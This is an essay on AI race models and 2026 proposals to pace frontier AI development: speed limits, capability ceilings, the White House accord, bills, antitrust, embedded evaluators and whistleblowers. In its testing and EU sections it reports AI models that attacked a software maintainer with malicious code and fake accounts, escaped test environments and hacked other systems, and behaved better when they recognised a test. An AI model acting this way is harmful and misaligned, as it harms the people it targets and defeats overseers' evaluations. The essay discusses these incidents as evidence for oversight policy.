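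Gan notes that publication would work less well in practice, because companies would publish late, keep some research private and help foreign rivals. The model also leaves out who would pay for research that everyone gets free. A company may stop spending billions on a lead it must immediately give away. In this model that is a benefit, since the aim is to slow down, but it would also delay whatever good the technology could do.

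In contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger usually grew as teams knew more about each other's capabilities. Openness helps Fudenberg and Koh's companies because they can use what they learn to punish cheating, which Armstrong's teams can't do. A later reply, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that even when companies can't punish cheating, information can lower the danger or raise it. Companies compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover they are close.

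### An experiment with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online and paired them as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

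The analysis covers 338 players, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time. They chose it in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% at both 60% and 90%. At a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would each expect about 59 points over an average race of nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Their other findings come from looking for patterns afterwards, so they are weaker evidence. The clearest is that players copied each other, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

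The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. Without the control for the player's first-round choice, the effect is no longer statistically significant. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when unsafe choices move a player forward faster.

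The copying matters more for AI policy, because it supports the idea that one company's carelessness spreads to others. But strangers playing for £2 are a poor stand-in for a company's board, and an unsafe choice in the game could ruin only the player who made it. Every race had two players, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a third player would have made the others more careful.

### What the models leave out

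In Gan's model, no company runs out of money. The number of companies is an input, and customers' payments don't affect the decision to wait, so the model can't show whether a long delay would drive out poorer companies. If a rule meant to slow three companies bankrupted one, the other two would still be bound by it, but there would be one fewer competitor. The companies in the model also start out equal, whereas a rich company might be able to buy enough computing to race harder than a poor one.

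Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits, but their model has no new entrants and no government to lobby. A real incumbent could support a slowdown because it keeps newcomers out, then press for exemptions once the newcomers were gone.

A monopoly looks safest in several of these models partly because the models leave out the harms of monopoly. Catastrophe in them means a disaster that ruins the companies, so a company that kept full control of a very powerful AI and used it to overcharge customers or dominate a government would count as a success. Even the coordinated companies in Gan's model consider only their own value, and they accept a 6% chance of catastrophe without accounting for what everyone else would lose.

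In Gan's model, every company knows how much another month of delay would reduce the danger. A regulator setting a common rule would also need a good estimate of this. If only one developer were left, the estimate would come from the company the rule was meant to slow down, and the regulator would have no rival's estimate to check it against.

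## The 2026 proposals to slow AI, and who would check the companies

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so most proposals from companies and politicians in 2026 would slow all the leading developers together. The proposals differ in who would set the limit, what it would measure, and who could tell if a company broke it.

### Anthropic's speed limit and OpenAI's ceiling

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed that the government regulate them similarly. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The tester could be a public agency like the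 FAA, or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The second option is close to how Europe certifies medical devices.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow the building of models as well as their release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the danger.

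His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. He wants the law to make companies assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He also wants a speed limit that would stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and slower progress at the frontier generally. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

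OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wants companies to share one measure of capability, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

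For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for an even choice among four words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on all the leading developers to agree on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond their understanding.

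Perplexity is a weak basis for a limit, though it has the advantage of being a single number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a model learns from rewards and can become much better at a task without predicting text any better.

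The two companies' proposals would affect the leader and its rivals in opposite ways. In an invented example, the leader's model scores 100 on some scale, its closest follower's scores 90, and each gains 5 points a month. A speed limit would hold every company to 1 point a month. A ceiling would let them improve at any speed up to 105, then hold them there for a year.

| Rule | Time for the follower to match the leader's present model | Gap after a year |
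|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 10 points |
| Speed limit | 10 months | 10 points |
| Ceiling | 2 months | None |

The speed limit makes the leader's advantage last five times as long, while the ceiling removes it. Anthropic, which has the larger sales, favors the speed limit, and OpenAI, whose sales have stalled, favors the ceiling. That could be coincidence, since both proposals have a serious safety argument. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would also most constrain the company that uses AI most in its own research, which may be Anthropic.

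### The White House accord

On September 29, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor check it again, and have a board committee receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

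The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not delay any company. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

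On paper, the accord resembles the nuclear industry's self-policing, which also kept its findings among the owners. But nuclear inspectors came from rival companies, poor grades raised an owner's insurance bill, and a federal regulator could close the plant. Under the accord, reports of a problem go no further than the company's own directors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings may prove more useful, since the companies can use them to share what went wrong.

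### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give the government more power than the accord does, but none is law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. In return, the draft would override state AI laws.

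Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three leading proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The wait would fall on companies whose models officials judged dangerous. In July Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought an earlier version could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.
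- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so every company at the frontier would wait each time.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

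The MONITOR Act comes closest to the rules for drugs and aircraft, and would favor companies with deep pockets in the same way. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on a model and approval takes three months. Tying up that money would cost about $19 million if its investors require 8% a year and $57 million if they require 25%. The model also loses value while it waits. If the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, rivals will be able to match the model for 47% less after three months. A company waiting to release its only product has no income during this time, unlike one with older models on sale.

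The company could keep using the model in its own research during the three months unless the approval rule also covered internal deployment. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could examine a model during that time, which makes the draft better designed for AI than a copy of drug approval would be.

An administration could also use an approval power for political ends, such as punishing a company it dislikes. The government had already ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". To prevent such abuse, Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to the four dangers and guard against favoritism.

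### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most detailed case against Amodei. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic proposed slowing the race while it was winning, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic wants the government to make every company adopt the tests and audits it already carries out, which would cost its rivals more. Karpf also expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather have regulators use existing law, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive.

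Thompson, who thinks slower progress would suit the leading companies, had argued three months earlier that Anthropic's sincere belief in safety gave it a convenient license to pursue its own interests, for example by collecting sensitive customer data and secretly sabotaging would-be competitors. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because it implies that a company takes over a regulator someone else created, whereas he thinks big business created the AI rules itself.

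Other critics object to the warnings themselves. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls them a misdirection play by executives who talk like "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that somebody else should prevent. The writer Cory Doctorow made a related argument in *The real AI fight* (2023), saying that those who want to speed AI up and those who fear extinction both believe it is about to become enormously powerful, and that their quarrel draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

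Start-up investors have made this charge longest. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that some chief executives wanted rules that would create a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which he wrote with his partner Ben Horowitz, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Smaller developers raised similar concerns in 2024, when the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 100 founders opposed a California bill, SB 1047, partly because its required shutdown switch could discourage companies from publishing open models that start-ups build on. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest in the outcome, because it makes money when start-ups grow. It has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing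 for years.

### How far the replies answer it

Supporters of the rules reply that small companies would be exempt. California's current law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A university laboratory or a ten-person start-up is far below both thresholds. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush small firms directly, but it doesn't help a company trying to reach the frontier, which will cross the thresholds just as its costs peak. Start-ups that build products on frontier models would also wait longer for better ones.

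Exemptions also create safety risks. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The 13-fold yearly fall in costs makes this worse, because an exempt company may be able to afford next year an ability that only its richer rivals can afford now.

A second reply is that compliance is cheap next to training. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, they add 2% to a $1 billion training run and 40% to a $50 million one, so the burden is light if the threshold exempts the cheaper runs. But the figures for the MONITOR Act suggest that delay is the larger cost. For a company with expensive capital, three months of waiting costs nearly three times as much as the paperwork, before counting lost sales.

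The third reply is that a self-interested proposal can still work, and the critics' case is weakest here. A rule that kept drunk captains out of a harbor would benefit their rivals, but it would also benefit everyone else. Whether slowing AI reduces the danger depends on what companies do with the time, not on their executives' motives. For example, Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would wait to list on the stock market until it could "make confident safety decisions", while Radar Digital reports that the company has also had trouble raising money. Both reasons would produce the same delay, so little can be learned from the motive.

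A company's motives matter when the government must rely on its word. RCA's warning about FM radio did harm because the commission had no good way to check it. If Congress lets Anthropic or OpenAI choose the measure and report the results, their interests deserve strong suspicion. Amodei's position on lawsuits and state laws counts somewhat in his favor, because an incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for one national rule and immunity if it complied.

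### Antitrust

Companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to sell less or to sell later. American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious offenses, and courts usually condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

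AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer to put rules around safety talks until Washington offers real leadership.

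Safety is a poor defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and held that this was a question for Congress.

The history of the car industry gives regulators reason to be wary of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of having agreed for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement. Both cases were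 about companies coordinating to slow down technology that protected the public. An AI agreement with a broad exemption could do the same, for instance by setting a common level of safety spending that no company had reason to exceed.

A pact among the leaders would not by itself keep newcomers out, so "moat-digging" is not quite the right accusation. Outsiders could carry on at full speed and catch up. The pact would instead hurt the leaders' customers through higher prices and worse models. It would protect the leaders from newcomers only if a licensing rule bound everyone else too, so officials should be most suspicious of a company that asks for both.

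A broad antitrust exemption also seems unnecessary. If Congress or a regulator sets the speed limit, companies can obey it without any agreement among themselves. They can already lobby together for such a law. They can usually share safety methods and accident reports, because courts weigh the benefits of that kind of cooperation. An urgent, temporary pact might be possible under the Defense Production Act, which lets officials convene competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defense. The companies get a defense against antitrust claims, and the government attends the meetings and keeps records. FEMA used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the power extends to slowing an industry down, but its safeguards would suit any exemption Congress might write.

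### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these proposals depend on outsiders being able to see what a company is doing. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for this, and he says they have begun work at Anthropic. As an example he named METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks and whether they might escape control. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

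Karpf doubts that such people would stay independent. He had seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for one. If the company's own investors paid competitive salaries, he thinks, the evaluators would be no more independent than Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

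METR limits its financial dependence on AI companies by not accepting payment for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing. But it has no authority over them, and an evaluator that a company can dismiss will hesitate to publish anything that would get it dismissed. Boeing's authorized representatives had legal authority and still failed to pass on what they knew about MCAS, because Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

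Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replies that they are effective because the government requires them. But government backing isn't enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. He reported in 2009 that its examiners, many of whom worked inside the banks, had deferred to them too much. Rotating evaluators between companies, as the nuclear industry does, would reduce this deference, but it requires several companies.

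### Government testers and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known government tester. Its funding has been about £66 million a year, less than half a day's sales for Anthropic at the current rate, and it tests models with the developers' cooperation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) shows how much a capable outsider can find. In a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that nobody came to harm. When it replayed the test, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

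To its credit, the institute disclosed a mistake in its own test, and Anthropic published an assessment too. But the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. A model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than it will elsewhere, so testing before release could come to reassure officials more than it should.

In the United States, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has outlined six principles to guide new laws and executive action on frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The principles, which are not yet a bill, would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

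Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). At November sales rates, 3% would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic and $1.5 billion for OpenAI. By comparison, Cruise's fines for concealing what happened to an injured woman came to about $2.1 million.

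Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) had described earlier questions from the Commission about how the companies contain their models. Some lawyers think the law doesn't reach this conduct because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so whether the law applies may depend largely on whether an agent that escapes onto the internet still counts as being in a laboratory.

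If the exemption applies, a model will be least regulated in Europe during its most dangerous period. Even so, the Commission is a useful check on American companies because it doesn't depend on them for exports or national prestige. Foreign regulators provided the same kind of check on Boeing when they grounded the 737 MAX.

### Staff who speak out

Much of what the public knows about what happens inside AI companies comes from their employees. Basu cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that senior managers at OpenAI had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models broke into other organizations' systems.

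Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

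The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has a right to protect its secrets, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 for an alleged leak, and he said he had only sent outside colleagues a document for comment. Nobody outside can settle either dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. Whoever is right, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have to worry that sharing too much could get them fired. OpenAI could remove much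 of that worry by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

The law offers safety staff limited protection. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain safety staff who report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so it isn't on the list of protected recipients. Adding accredited evaluators to that list would be a small change. Staff are also protected because a dismissed researcher can work for a rival, but this protection shrinks as the companies merge.

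### Slowing release without closing the market

Published standards would be the easiest improvement. If newcomers know before training which tests their models must pass, they can prepare, as makers of heart devices apparently could once the FDA published guidance. But AI standards go out of date faster than standards for stents, and the companies that know enough to write them are the ones they would govern. A government tester with its own staff could write better standards, and should revise them on a fixed, public schedule.

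If one public body tested models for dangerous biology and cyberattack capabilities, small developers wouldn't each have to pay for their own team of experts. But a queue could form, as it did with medical devices in Europe. If the body can test 20 models a year and companies submit 30, then after one year 10 models are waiting and a new arrival faces a six-month delay. The body would need enough money to keep up, and it shouldn't let companies go on selling old models unexamined while newcomers wait for their first certificate.

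Public funding can pay a small company's testing fees. The FDA already waives the fee of more than $4 million for a small company's first drug application. But a waiver doesn't cover the cost of waiting, which is higher. The remedy is a deadline for the regulator, though the FDA's record suggests that a deadline can lead it to approve doubtful products. A better rule might let the regulator extend the deadline once, if it publishes its reasons.

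Giving independent evaluators access to AI companies would add the least delay, because they can work while a company trains a model and continue after release. The law would have to let them enter the companies, examine unreleased models and publish serious findings, and companies would lose the power to dismiss them. A levy on the largest developers could pay salaries high enough to keep the staff. Trade secrets would need protection, and the evaluators could still grow too close to the people they monitor. But they could also check how companies use models internally, which approval before release may miss, and a start-up could comply without pausing its work.
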